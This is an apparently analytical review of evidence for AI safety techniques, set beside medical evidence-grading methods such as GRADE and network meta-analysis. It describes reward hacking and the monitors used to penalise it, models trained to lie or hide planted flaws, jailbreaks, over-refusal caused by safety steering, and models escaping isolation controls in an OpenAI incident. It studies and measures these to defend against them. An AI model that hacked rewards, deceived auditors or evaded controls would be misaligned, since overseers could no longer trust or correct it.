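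The November experiments did not test inoculation prompting, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared it with penalties and data filtering in a separate testbed. All the interventions brought hacking below 20%. Inoculation reduced hacking faster than penalties, but the model's real task performance fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with penalties it kept improving. Filtering hacks out of the examples used before reinforcement learning also preserved performance, and kept hacking near zero throughout. All these methods relied on knowing which answers were hacks, which a lab facing an unknown loophole would not know.

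*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compares several interventions that use the same warning signal and differ only in how training responds to it. Scaling down the learning signal from suspected hacks worked better than subtracting a fixed amount, because scaling has the strongest effect on the hacks that earn the highest rewards. This suggests that a lab comparing two monitors should use the same response to warnings from both, or it may mistake the effect of the response for the effect of the monitor.

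### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared far more methods than a human team could. They took ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking, and paired each with an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and see the model's score. The agents shared results on a forum and a leaderboard.

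The score is the share of the available improvement, or headroom, that a method achieves:

headroom closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half its headroom, as does one that goes from 0.90 to 0.95, so equal scores can reflect very different changes in behaviour. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. This discourages methods that produce uneven results. For example, closing 50%, 50% and 2% of the headroom on three benchmarks gives a geometric mean of 17%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%.

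For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. Multi-turn conversations run by an AI auditor showed improvement in nearly every case. Gains from optimising on a single benchmark did not generalise, so using a variety of benchmarks seems to matter a good deal.

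The study's claim that the methods preserved general ability is weaker. The team rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of just under 11 to 13 points or so. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. A lab would want to know about a loss of that size. The authors acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

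For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents could try again after seeing their scores, while the researchers submitted written ideas that they could not revise after a test. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a researcher who had seen that result would presumably have changed something. The automated result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the human and automated results as a direct comparison.

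In a second, fairer experiment, the team started 30 new automated runs from a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, with the same failures, models and rules. The two groups performed about equally well, so a specific suggestion from an experienced researcher had no measurable benefit. Human ideas may still have mattered, since every run began by reading human research.

Another test used a model closer to what a lab would release. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Trained on Sonnet's best selection, about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% that the released model scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, so the gap might be wider on a measure it had not used. Nobody has tested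 whether any of the study's gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Honesty training and lie detection

A lab worried about false answers can try to make its model more truthful or to detect when it lies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested both approaches on models with a real tendency to mislead. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square, but the models sometimes answer correctly, so they have evidently learned the facts. The researchers wrote 90 questions, compiled more than 1,500 facts that answers could contain, and worked mainly with two Qwen3 models.

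General honesty training, on examples unrelated to the censored topics, had the largest effect on the smaller model. It raised the share of facts the model revealed over ten answers to each question from 26% to 73%. Filling the prompt with earlier truthful answers also worked well, as did having the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format. These two methods need no training and transferred to much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

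It's less clear that honesty training teaches honesty, because training on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, perhaps by weakening their censorship. A lab that had only compared honesty training with an untreated model would have wrongly attributed some of the gain to the data's focus on honesty.

One way to detect false answers was to show the model its own answer as though another model had written it, then ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. A probe used less compute but did worse than this method on the larger Qwen3 model and about equally well on the smaller one. Asking the model to confess was unreliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

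Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also found simple prompting hard to beat. Their specially trained detectors barely outperformed it on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and larger prompted models often did better. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested four detectors on 31 open models that researchers had told to lie, and the detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. However, they transferred poorly to 13 models that had learned to lie in training, which is closer to the case a lab fears.

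### Audits of models with planted flaws

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing methods by testing them on models with planted flaws. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the denial, which made 56 models. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each attempt succeeded if one of the investigator's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

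The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary chat alone. The best addition raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many plain-text openings and collecting the target model's continuations. Tools that examine the target's internals did less well. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered model often reported faults it did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

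The ranking of tools depended heavily on how the models had acquired their flaws. Text continuation found over 80% of behaviours that the models had learned from documents describing them. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training to deny their behaviour, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A lab does not know which group its own model's flaws would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing tools on many types of model.

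A useful tool can also fail because the investigator uses it badly. When the investigator had to write its own text openings, it did not try this method in two thirds of the audits where it could have, and its overall success was no better than with chat alone. The comparison tested the tools with only one fairly small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, and the ranking might differ with a stronger one.

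Planted flaws may also not closely resemble natural ones. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of models trained to misbehave. For most families, it found only limited evidence that the models believed their supposed lies were false. If a model had come to believe the falsehood, a method might have failed to extract the truth because the model did not believe it.

### Constitutional adapters

Some techniques change a model's behaviour while it is running, without changing its original parameters. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) compared several such techniques, mainly on Qwen3.5-4B with three training runs each. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters, here about 0.01% of the model's size, that an operator can switch on or adjust in strength.

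The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. They wrote a matching set based on a handbook with no ethical content, about working carefully. They trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first to remove effects that came only from the documents' style. This control mattered because the handbook adapter alone made the model easier to jailbreak.

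Against fixed, single-message jailbreaks, the adapters did about as well as a written safety instruction or "refusal steering", which pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with refusing. The adapters did better in longer exchanges. When long passages of text separated the safety instruction from the attack, the instruction made the model less safe than it was with no instruction, while the adapters remained effective. Against attackers who adjusted their approach over several turns, the constitution adapter raised the defence's success rate by about 15 percentage points over an undefended model, and the subtracted version raised it by about 30, more than three times the gain from refusal steering.

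At the strength used for those tests, the subtracted adapters and refusal steering both increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, and the adapters also reduced coding and tool-use scores. A model can appear safer just by refusing more often, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of needless refusals constant. Lowet and Kurzeja also varied the strength, and one form of the adapter beat refusal steering on multi-turn attacks at every setting. The effects on three other model families were in the same direction but smaller and less consistent.

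### Which rankings have held up?

The December benchmark and *Countdown-Code* both support the best-supported ranking, which puts penalties with an accurate monitor ahead of inoculation prompting for stopping a known hack while keeping performance. Prompted lie detection has also been competitive with more specialised detectors in two studies. Plain text continuation did well on censored models and, when used with a helper, on models with planted flaws, though the two studies share an author. Having the model write the user's next message was among the best audit tools when used with a helper, but it failed badly on the censored models.

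The larger experiment did not reproduce the advantage of a probe penalty over a more accurate monitor, or the general advantage of penalties over screening. The code is public, so other teams can check more of this. An outside user reports that the December project replicates, in a comment on its Manifund funding page, *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, but gives no numbers. The automated-researcher and adapter results have had no comparable outside test.

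Many of the choices a lab faces remain untested. None of these studies compares a training fix with a deployment monitor on the same model and the same harm, which is the choice between T and M. None compares alignment pretraining with inoculation prompting, or tests whether honesty training or a lie detector would prevent more harmful falsehoods. Lowet and Kurzeja did not compare their adapters with full alignment training, and suspect that the adapters would add less to a model that had already received a lot of it. Comparing results across the existing studies cannot fill these gaps, because an audit's success rate and a reduction in hacking have no common unit.

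| Study | Technique | Comparator | Model | Outcome | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 benchmark | Penalty, perfect monitor | Screening, perfect monitor | Qwen3-4B | About 0% hacking against 0.9% | Penalty, narrowly |
| December 2025 benchmark | Penalty, 80% accurate probe | Penalty, 90% accurate monitor with random errors | Qwen3-4B | 0% hacking against 15%, three runs each | Probe |
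| Wong and colleagues | Penalty, ordinary probe or judge | Penalty, monitor with random errors | Qwen3-4B | Most probe and judge runs hacked | Random-error monitor |
| Wong and colleagues | Improved judge | Improved probe | Qwen3-4B, biographies | Hacking down 86.2 points against 9 | Judge |
| *Countdown-Code* | Penalties or data filtering | Inoculation prompting | Model in a separate testbed | All below 20% hacking; task performance differed | Penalties and filtering |
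| Chen and colleagues | Best automated method | Best human idea | Open models, 2–7 billion parameters | More headroom closed on seven of seven failures | Automated, on unequal terms |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Honesty training | No treatment | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 73% of facts revealed against 26% | Honesty training |
| Casademunt and colleagues | Model classifies its own answers | Probe | Two Qwen3 models | Better on the larger, about equal on the smaller | Self-classification |
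| Sheshadri and colleagues | Text continuation with a helper model | Ordinary chat | Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% of audits succeeded against 35.5% | Text continuation, except on the hardest models |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Subtracted constitutional adapter | Refusal steering | Qwen3.5-4B | Over three times the gain against multi-turn attacks | Adapter |

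## How should weak and indirect evidence be graded?

Doctors often have to choose between treatments that nobody has compared properly, and medicine has developed rules for doing so. Evidence-based medicine bases the choice on a systematic review of the relevant studies instead of on habit or one favourable paper. When the studies are poor, reviewers still use them, but they rate how far to trust the result and publish their reasons. The most widely used rating system is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which a group of health researchers began developing in 2000. Over 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it.

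### How GRADE works

Reviewers first specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes. They then rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same studies can provide strong evidence about one outcome and little about another. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of compression stockings on long flights. Nine trials provide high-certainty evidence that stockings reduce symptomless blood clots, from about 10 per 1,000 low-risk passengers to 1 per 1,000. But none of the 2,821 participants died or developed a clot with symptoms, so the trials could not estimate the effect on these more serious outcomes. Similarly, an AI lab with many benchmark results and no catastrophes has little basis for estimating how much a safety measure reduces the risk of catastrophe.

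GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, starts at high. Observational studies start at low, because the people who received the treatment may have differed from the others in ways that affected the outcome. Some reviewers use a newer tool that starts every study at high, but they then usually lower observational studies by two levels because they weren't randomised.

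There are five reasons to lower the rating, and each normally costs one level, or two if the problem is very serious:

- **Risk of bias:** the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the result, for instance by letting the people who judged the outcome know who had received the treatment.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies give widely different results and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies answer a different question from the reviewers' own. They may involve other patients, or measure a surrogate outcome, which is a measurable result that stands in for the one that matters.
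- **Imprecision:** the studies have so few participants or events that the treatment might plausibly help a lot or not at all.
- **Publication bias:** researchers have probably left unfavourable studies unpublished. Reviewers suspect this when all the published studies are small and industry paid for them.

Three things can raise the rating, usually only for observational studies. The first is a large effect, roughly a halving or doubling of the risk, that no obvious bias explains. For example, observational studies found that bicycle helmets cut the odds of head injury by about 69%. The second is a dose-response pattern. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of cardiovascular events by about a third at low doses and more than doubled it at higher ones, which would be unlikely if the drug were harmless. The third is that every plausible bias works against the finding. Private for-profit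 hospitals had higher death rates than not-for-profit ones, even though the for-profit hospitals' patients were probably less ill.

### From certainty to a recommendation

A GRADE panel judges the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of its recommendation. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013) call this separation the system's defining feature in the *GRADE Handbook*. Excellent evidence can therefore lead to a weak recommendation. For example, high-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months in some patients with inoperable lung cancer, but the chemotherapy also makes them more ill, so reasonable patients may choose differently.

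*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to make a strong recommendation only when certainty in the evidence is high or moderate, except in special circumstances. The *GRADE Handbook* lists five. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. The medical examples below come from the handbook, except avian influenza, which comes from MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*. The AI examples are only analogies.

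| Circumstance | Medical example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment may help in a life-threatening situation | Give oseltamivir for avian influenza, on evidence from seasonal influenza | Isolate a model that may be able to attack outside systems |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or high cost is well established | Do not scan healthy people from head to toe for cancer | Reject a measure that ruins the model's usefulness for a speculative gain |
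| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly less harmful | Treat an early stomach lymphoma by eradicating a bacterium before trying radiotherapy or surgery | Choose the monitor with fewer false alarms when two seem to catch as much |
| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more harmful | Avoid ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy | Avoid the training method that may teach a model to hide misconduct |
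| The benefit is modest, and there may be catastrophic harm | Avoid testosterone in men with prostate cancer | Delay a useful model that may help people build weapons |

These exceptions can justify acting on weak evidence, but someone must still decide which one applies. Monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs could be strongly recommended as a small expense in a life-threatening situation, or strongly recommended against as a very high expense for an uncertain benefit. A lab using GRADE would have to write down which view it holds, though GRADE does not settle the disagreement.

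### Grading an alignment technique

Alignment pretraining is a convenient test case. Suppose a frontier lab wants to know whether adding documents about well-behaved AI systems would reduce the serious harm its next model causes, compared with ordinary text. The main evidence is the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which such documents cut harmful choices from 34% to 9% after the usual further training. One reasonable grading would be:

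| Step | Judgement | Rating after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The researchers controlled what each model read, so the study resembles a trial | High |
| Risk of bias | The models chose between fixed answers, which left little to the scorer's judgement | High |
| Inconsistency | There is only one study, so no results conflict | High |
| Indirectness | The models were small, had little reinforcement learning and answered questions instead of acting: down two levels | Low |
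| Imprecision | The team trained one model on each kind of text: down one level | Very low |
| Publication bias | A single study gives no basis for a judgement | Very low |
| Reasons to raise | The effect is large, but on a surrogate outcome | Very low |

A large effect normally reassures reviewers because a weak study design is unlikely to have produced all of it, but the main doubt here is whether the effect carries over to frontier models and real actions. Its size in small models is little evidence of that. If the question is only whether these documents change the written answers of small models, there is no deduction for indirectness and the rating is moderate. The "very low" rating therefore applies to the evidence for using the technique on frontier models to change real actions, and it doesn't mean that the technique fails.

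The scheme fits AI badly because its four levels would hardly separate the current techniques. Nearly all the evidence for them is indirect, and much of it comes from a few training runs. A lab would learn more from the reasons for each deduction than from the final grade. For example, repeating the same experiment would help if the main problem is imprecision, but not if it is indirectness.

A large number of test questions is also easy to mistake for a large sample. In a trial with 4,000 patients, each person responds separately to the treatment, but putting 4,000 questions to one model is closer to measuring a single patient 4,000 times. The results show precisely how that model behaves, but very little about how much the result would vary if the team trained it again.

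GRADE summaries also assume that a treatment's relative effect stays roughly constant between groups. A drug that cuts risk by a quarter would lower an 80% risk to 60% and a 20% risk to 15%. Schünemann and colleagues cite evidence for this assumption in medicine. If the assumption held for alignment pretraining, a model that took a seriously harmful action in 10 of every 100,000 tasks would take one in about 2.6 with the added documents. Nobody has shown that it does hold there, and the few harmful actions left in a well-trained model may be the ones this technique cannot prevent.

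Evidence about AI models soon goes out of date, whereas an old trial of aspirin is still useful because patients change slowly. Reviewers could treat outdated results as indirect evidence, but they would have to repeat that judgement for each new model.

### Comparing two techniques through a shared control

Researchers usually compare a new technique with an untreated model, so two techniques may have the same control even though nobody has tested them against each other. Medicine has a simple method for this case, which *Assessing the comparative effects of interventions in COPD*, a tutorial for clinicians, traces to work by Bucher and colleagues in 1997. If *d* is the measured effect of a technique relative to the control, then

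*d*(A, B) = *d*(A, control) − *d*(B, control).

The uncertainty grows even though the effects are subtracted. The errors in two separate studies are independent, so their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add:

variance of *d*(A, B) = variance of *d*(A, control) + variance of *d*(B, control).

Suppose each study reports a log odds ratio. The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, and the odds ratio is the odds with the technique divided by the odds without it. Its logarithm is zero if the technique makes no difference and negative if it reduces failures. Technique A has a log odds ratio of −1.5 with a standard error of 0.4, and B has −1.0 with a standard error of 0.3. If the model fails 20% of the time without either technique, A would reduce this to about 5% and B to about 8%.

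The estimated difference is −1.5 − (−1.0) = −0.5, in favour of A, with a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.3²) = √0.25 = 0.5. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1.5 to +0.5, which includes a large advantage for A and a moderate one for B. Both techniques clearly beat the control, since neither of their own intervals comes near zero, but the difference between them is only one standard error, which is too small for a lab to rank one above the other.

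Indirect comparison also needs more training runs to rank A and B with the same precision, because it combines the random error of four groups (A, B and two controls) instead of two. If the groups have similar variability, a direct test with the same total number of runs has a quarter of the variance, since all the runs go to A and B.

Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, advise reviewers never to ignore the controls and compare A's failure rate in one paper with B's in another, because this loses the benefit of randomisation within each trial. A technique tested on a model that already had an unusually low failure rate would look good even if it had no effect. Readers of AI papers make this mistake whenever they rank techniques by the final scores in different papers.

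### Network meta-analysis and transitivity

Network meta-analysis extends the method to many treatments. Reviewers link each pair of treatments that someone has compared, then use chains of these links to estimate the remaining differences. Where direct and indirect estimates both exist, reviewers average them, giving more weight to the more precise one. If a head-to-head test of A and B found a difference of +0.2, in favour of B, with a standard error of 0.5, it would get the same weight as the indirect estimate. The combined difference would be −0.15 with a standard error of about 0.35, so the order of A and B would be even less certain than before.

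The method depends on transitivity, meaning that the sets of studies are similar, on average, in everything that could change the relative effects. Chaimani and colleagues imagine some trials that compare dietary advice from a dietitian and a doctor, and others that compare advice from a dietitian and a nurse. If patients saw the dietitian weekly in one set of trials and monthly in the other, the two sets would have different controls, and the subtraction would give a misleading estimate of how doctors' advice compares with nurses'.

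Some differences between studies are harmless. *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis* explains that trials may differ in how well patients would do without treatment, provided this doesn't change how they respond to it. Similarly, in AI studies, one base model may fail more often than another, as long as each safety technique would have the same relative effect on both.

That condition is hard to accept for current safety studies. The "untreated" model may have had no safety training in one paper and a great deal in another, and a technique probably adds less to a model that is already well trained. The relative effect of two techniques can also depend on the benchmark. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, an improved judge and an improved probe reduced hacking about equally on medical questions, but the judge did far better on biographies. An indirect comparison that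 took the judge's result from one task and the probe's from the other could put either one ahead.

Transitivity also requires that a single trial could, in principle, test all the treatments. Chaimani and colleagues describe cancer drugs that break this rule because some suit only early-stage patients and others only later-stage ones. Similarly, a lab that has already trained its model can add a monitor but can no longer filter the pretraining text. The two techniques belong in one network only if the lab is deciding before training begins.

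Even in medicine, reviewers disagree about how far to trust these networks. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, Welton and colleagues, 2024) defends the method but reports that most direct comparisons rest on only one or two trials, and that violations of the method's core assumption are hard to detect. When Britain's health guidance body used a network to draft guidelines on depression, 23 members of parliament signed a motion calling it "a flawed methodology". Ades and colleagues recommend checking how much the evidence would have to change to alter the recommendation. In the example above, before the head-to-head test, an error of 0.5 in A's estimate would be enough to erase its lead over B, and a change of base model could easily cause an error of that size.

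*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* explains that in network meta-analyses, GRADE reviewers rate the direct and indirect evidence separately and take the higher rating unless the two disagree. Most pairs of AI safety techniques have no direct evidence to check against, and reviewers would rate the indirect evidence lower because the models and benchmarks differ. For now, a table ranking techniques on indirect evidence would look more exact than it is.

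### Is it evidence to know how a technique works?

Techniques often come with a plausible explanation of why they should work. Inoculation prompting, for example, is supposed to work because a model that has permission to cheat does not learn that it is the kind of system that cheats. Researchers disagree about how much to count evidence of mechanism, which is evidence about how an intervention produces its effect.

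Weak and indirect evidence usually has a small role in GRADE. *A CE/TA-stratified systematic review and evidence map of matcha and green tea* used animal and test-tube studies to judge plausibility and indirectness, but not to raise certainty about the effect in people.

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires both evidence that the outcome changes with the treatment and evidence that some mechanism could explain the change. This view is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A statistical link between treatment and outcome may come from chance or a hidden common cause, but this is less likely if a known mechanism connects them. A real mechanism may have no overall effect because another process cancels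 it, and only data on outcomes would show this.

Supporters of the thesis often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna in the 1840s. Deaths from childbed fever fell sharply after he made his colleagues disinfect their hands, but many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because he had no explanation they could accept. The case fits the thesis well as a description of how doctors form beliefs, but it makes the thesis much less appealing as advice, because the doctors should have disinfected their hands even without an explanation they accepted.

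Critics add that plausible mechanisms have misled doctors. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit, but front sleeping raised the risk of sudden infant death. Gilbert and colleagues estimated in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in Britain. Treatments can also work without anyone fully understanding how, as general anaesthetics have since the 1840s.

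The parachute argument comes from a satirical article by Smith and Pell, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (2003). They found no randomised trial of parachutes and suggested that the keenest supporters of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one. People now use the joke to argue that some measures so obviously work that asking for a trial is foolish. An AI lab could make the same case for a favourite safeguard.

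One reply is that parachutes already have excellent evidence. People who fall from aeroplanes without one almost always die, and people who use one almost always live. GRADE's rule on large effects covers such cases. Schünemann and colleagues similarly argue that a large series of patients can establish how often colonoscopy perforates the bowel, even without a control group, because the bowel almost never perforates spontaneously. In both cases, confidence comes from comparing a large effect with a known baseline.

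Another reply is that few treatments are like parachutes. In *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (2018), Hayes and colleagues found 35 practices that medical authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had carried out or begun trials of 22 of them, and the trials showed a clear benefit for only six. Yeh and colleagues then ran an actual trial, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018). Their 23 volunteers jumped from parked aircraft, from an average height of 0.6 metres, and parachutes made no difference. They were satirising trials that enrol only people in no danger. The same criticism applies quite well to safety tests on small models that could not do much harm.

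AI safety lacks the known baseline that makes the case for parachutes convincing. Nobody knows how often an unprotected frontier model would cause a catastrophe, so the absence of one after a lab adopts a measure is only weak evidence that the measure works. It may still be clear why a measure should work. For example, a model with no connection to the outside world cannot attack outside systems. But the safeguard a lab builds may differ from the one described in that reasoning. In OpenAI's July incident, models got past the controls meant to isolate them.

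*Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal about AI in healthcare, would give credit for a structured explanation backed by evidence, instead of relying on outcome data alone. It distinguishes arguments that a system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, and that the system can be trusted even when it is capable of harm and unconstrained. It focuses on the last of these, which it acknowledges the field is least equipped to make, and argues that the standard should be adopted now because the science is immature. Asking for an explanation is sensible because critics can then test its weakest step. But raising a technique's grade before anyone has tested that step would repeat the error about sleeping babies.

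Evidence about how a measure works seems most useful for judging indirect evidence. If researchers showed that added documents change something inside a small model, and that later reinforcement learning leaves this change intact, a lab would have better reason to expect the effect in its own model. It would still need to measure the effect there.

### What can expert surveys add?

GRADE has no starting level for expert opinion, because experts interpret evidence rather than produce it. But when evidence is this scarce, surveying many experts is quick and takes few resources. Three studies have done so, and none included the question that a lab choosing between techniques needs answered.

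The earliest survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), is now dated, since the leading models at the time included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts to judge 27 broad measures, and 76 replied. The experts stated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, and chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For third-party audits before deployment, 62% to 87% agreed, and for risk assessments before deployment, 70% to 86% did.

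These percentages show how many experts think a measure works, not how well it works. Suppose every expert thinks one measure would reduce a risk by 1%, while 60% think another would halve it and the rest think it would do nothing. The first measure gets 100% agreement and the second 60%, even though the average expected reduction is 1% for the first and 30% for the second. The percentages are also imprecise, because with 76 respondents, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the sample were random. The sample was not random, and people from industry made up only 8% of respondents compared with 17% of those invited.

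The survey's categories were also too broad for choosing among techniques. It grouped several reinforcement learning and fine-tuning methods under a single item, "harmlessness training", so its results cannot be used to compare them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five risks stayed above 10%.

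That difference suggests that the panel expects safety measures to help, but the study grouped the mitigations into a single package, so the figures don't show how much each would contribute. Saeri and colleagues state that the figures summarise expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. A lab could reasonably use the study to decide which dangers deserve attention, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but would still have to choose its measures.

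The third study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), came from the research organisation RAND. In January and February 2025, 24 experts based in the United States assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They judged the desirability and feasibility of most categories to be uncertain, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the study went on. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks most favourably, and mandatory audits among the least promising.

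Audits did very well in one study and badly in another, but the two studies used different panels and different questions. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that the law would require each measure, that companies would implement it properly and that a capable regulator would supervise them. The RAND panel had to consider how likely those conditions were. Both results can be right, which is a good reason not to turn either into a ranking.

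Experts may not be very good at picking techniques. When Chen and colleagues started automated research runs from experienced researchers' ideas, those runs did no better than runs in which the automated system chose its own direction. In a more useful survey, experts would estimate the size of the effect that each of two specific techniques would have on one harm in one model, and researchers would later score the estimates against an experiment.

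### Should policy wait for evidence?

Governments have to decide whether to require safety measures that nobody has validated. Almost everyone in this debate supports "evidence-based AI policy", but they disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing.

The case for waiting is that a useless rule does harm. It uses money and staff that could have gone to something better, it reassures people without protecting them, and it may be hard to repeal. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a moderate version of this position when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. Medicine's record supports this caution, since many medical practices that looked obviously right did poorly when tested.

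Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence. They conclude that regulation should aim first to produce evidence, and propose 15 goals for doing so.

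The case for acting on weak evidence depends largely on whether waiting would produce better evidence. Delaying a new drug normally gives researchers time to finish a trial, but delaying a rule about AI catastrophes may produce nothing comparable, because the most informative event would be the catastrophe itself. This is a strong argument for acting early when a measure is cheap and easy to reverse, but a much weaker one when a rule is costly and hard to undo, because a mistake could last for years.

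How much evidence a measure needs also depends on what a lab or regulator claims about it. Navaie argues that safety claims should require stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe and less reversible, and that reviewers should examine every such claim as though it were false. This standard is sensible for a lab that says a measure makes its model safe to release. A lab that adopts the same measure as a precaution, and does not use it to justify taking more risk, is claiming much less and needs less evidence.

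Disclosure rules avoid much of the dispute because they produce the evidence that both sides want. They also did well in both surveys, even though the surveys asked different questions. Incident reporting had the most support in the 2024 survey, and incentives to disclose risks were among the RAND panel's two favourites. For measures that do more than disclose, regulators could adapt a compromise from medicine, where a GRADE panel can recommend a treatment for use only in research. A regulator could similarly require a measure for a fixed period, on condition that labs collect and publish data on whether it works.

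## Why can a technique pass its tests and still fail?

In the 1980s, doctors had good reason to expect the drugs encainide and flecainide to save the lives of heart attack survivors. Many survivors have extra beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and the drugs suppressed these beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Doctors could count beats much sooner than they could count deaths, so they used the beats as a surrogate outcome for survival.

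The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether reducing extra heartbeats also reduced deaths. According to the trial register run by Veeva, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it reduced the extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. The drugs had therefore already passed the surrogate test in every patient in the main trial.

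The organisers stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drugs also increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that within a year 7% of treated patients had a cardiac arrest or died of an arrhythmia, compared with 4% on placebo. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the organisers stopped it too because of excess deaths.

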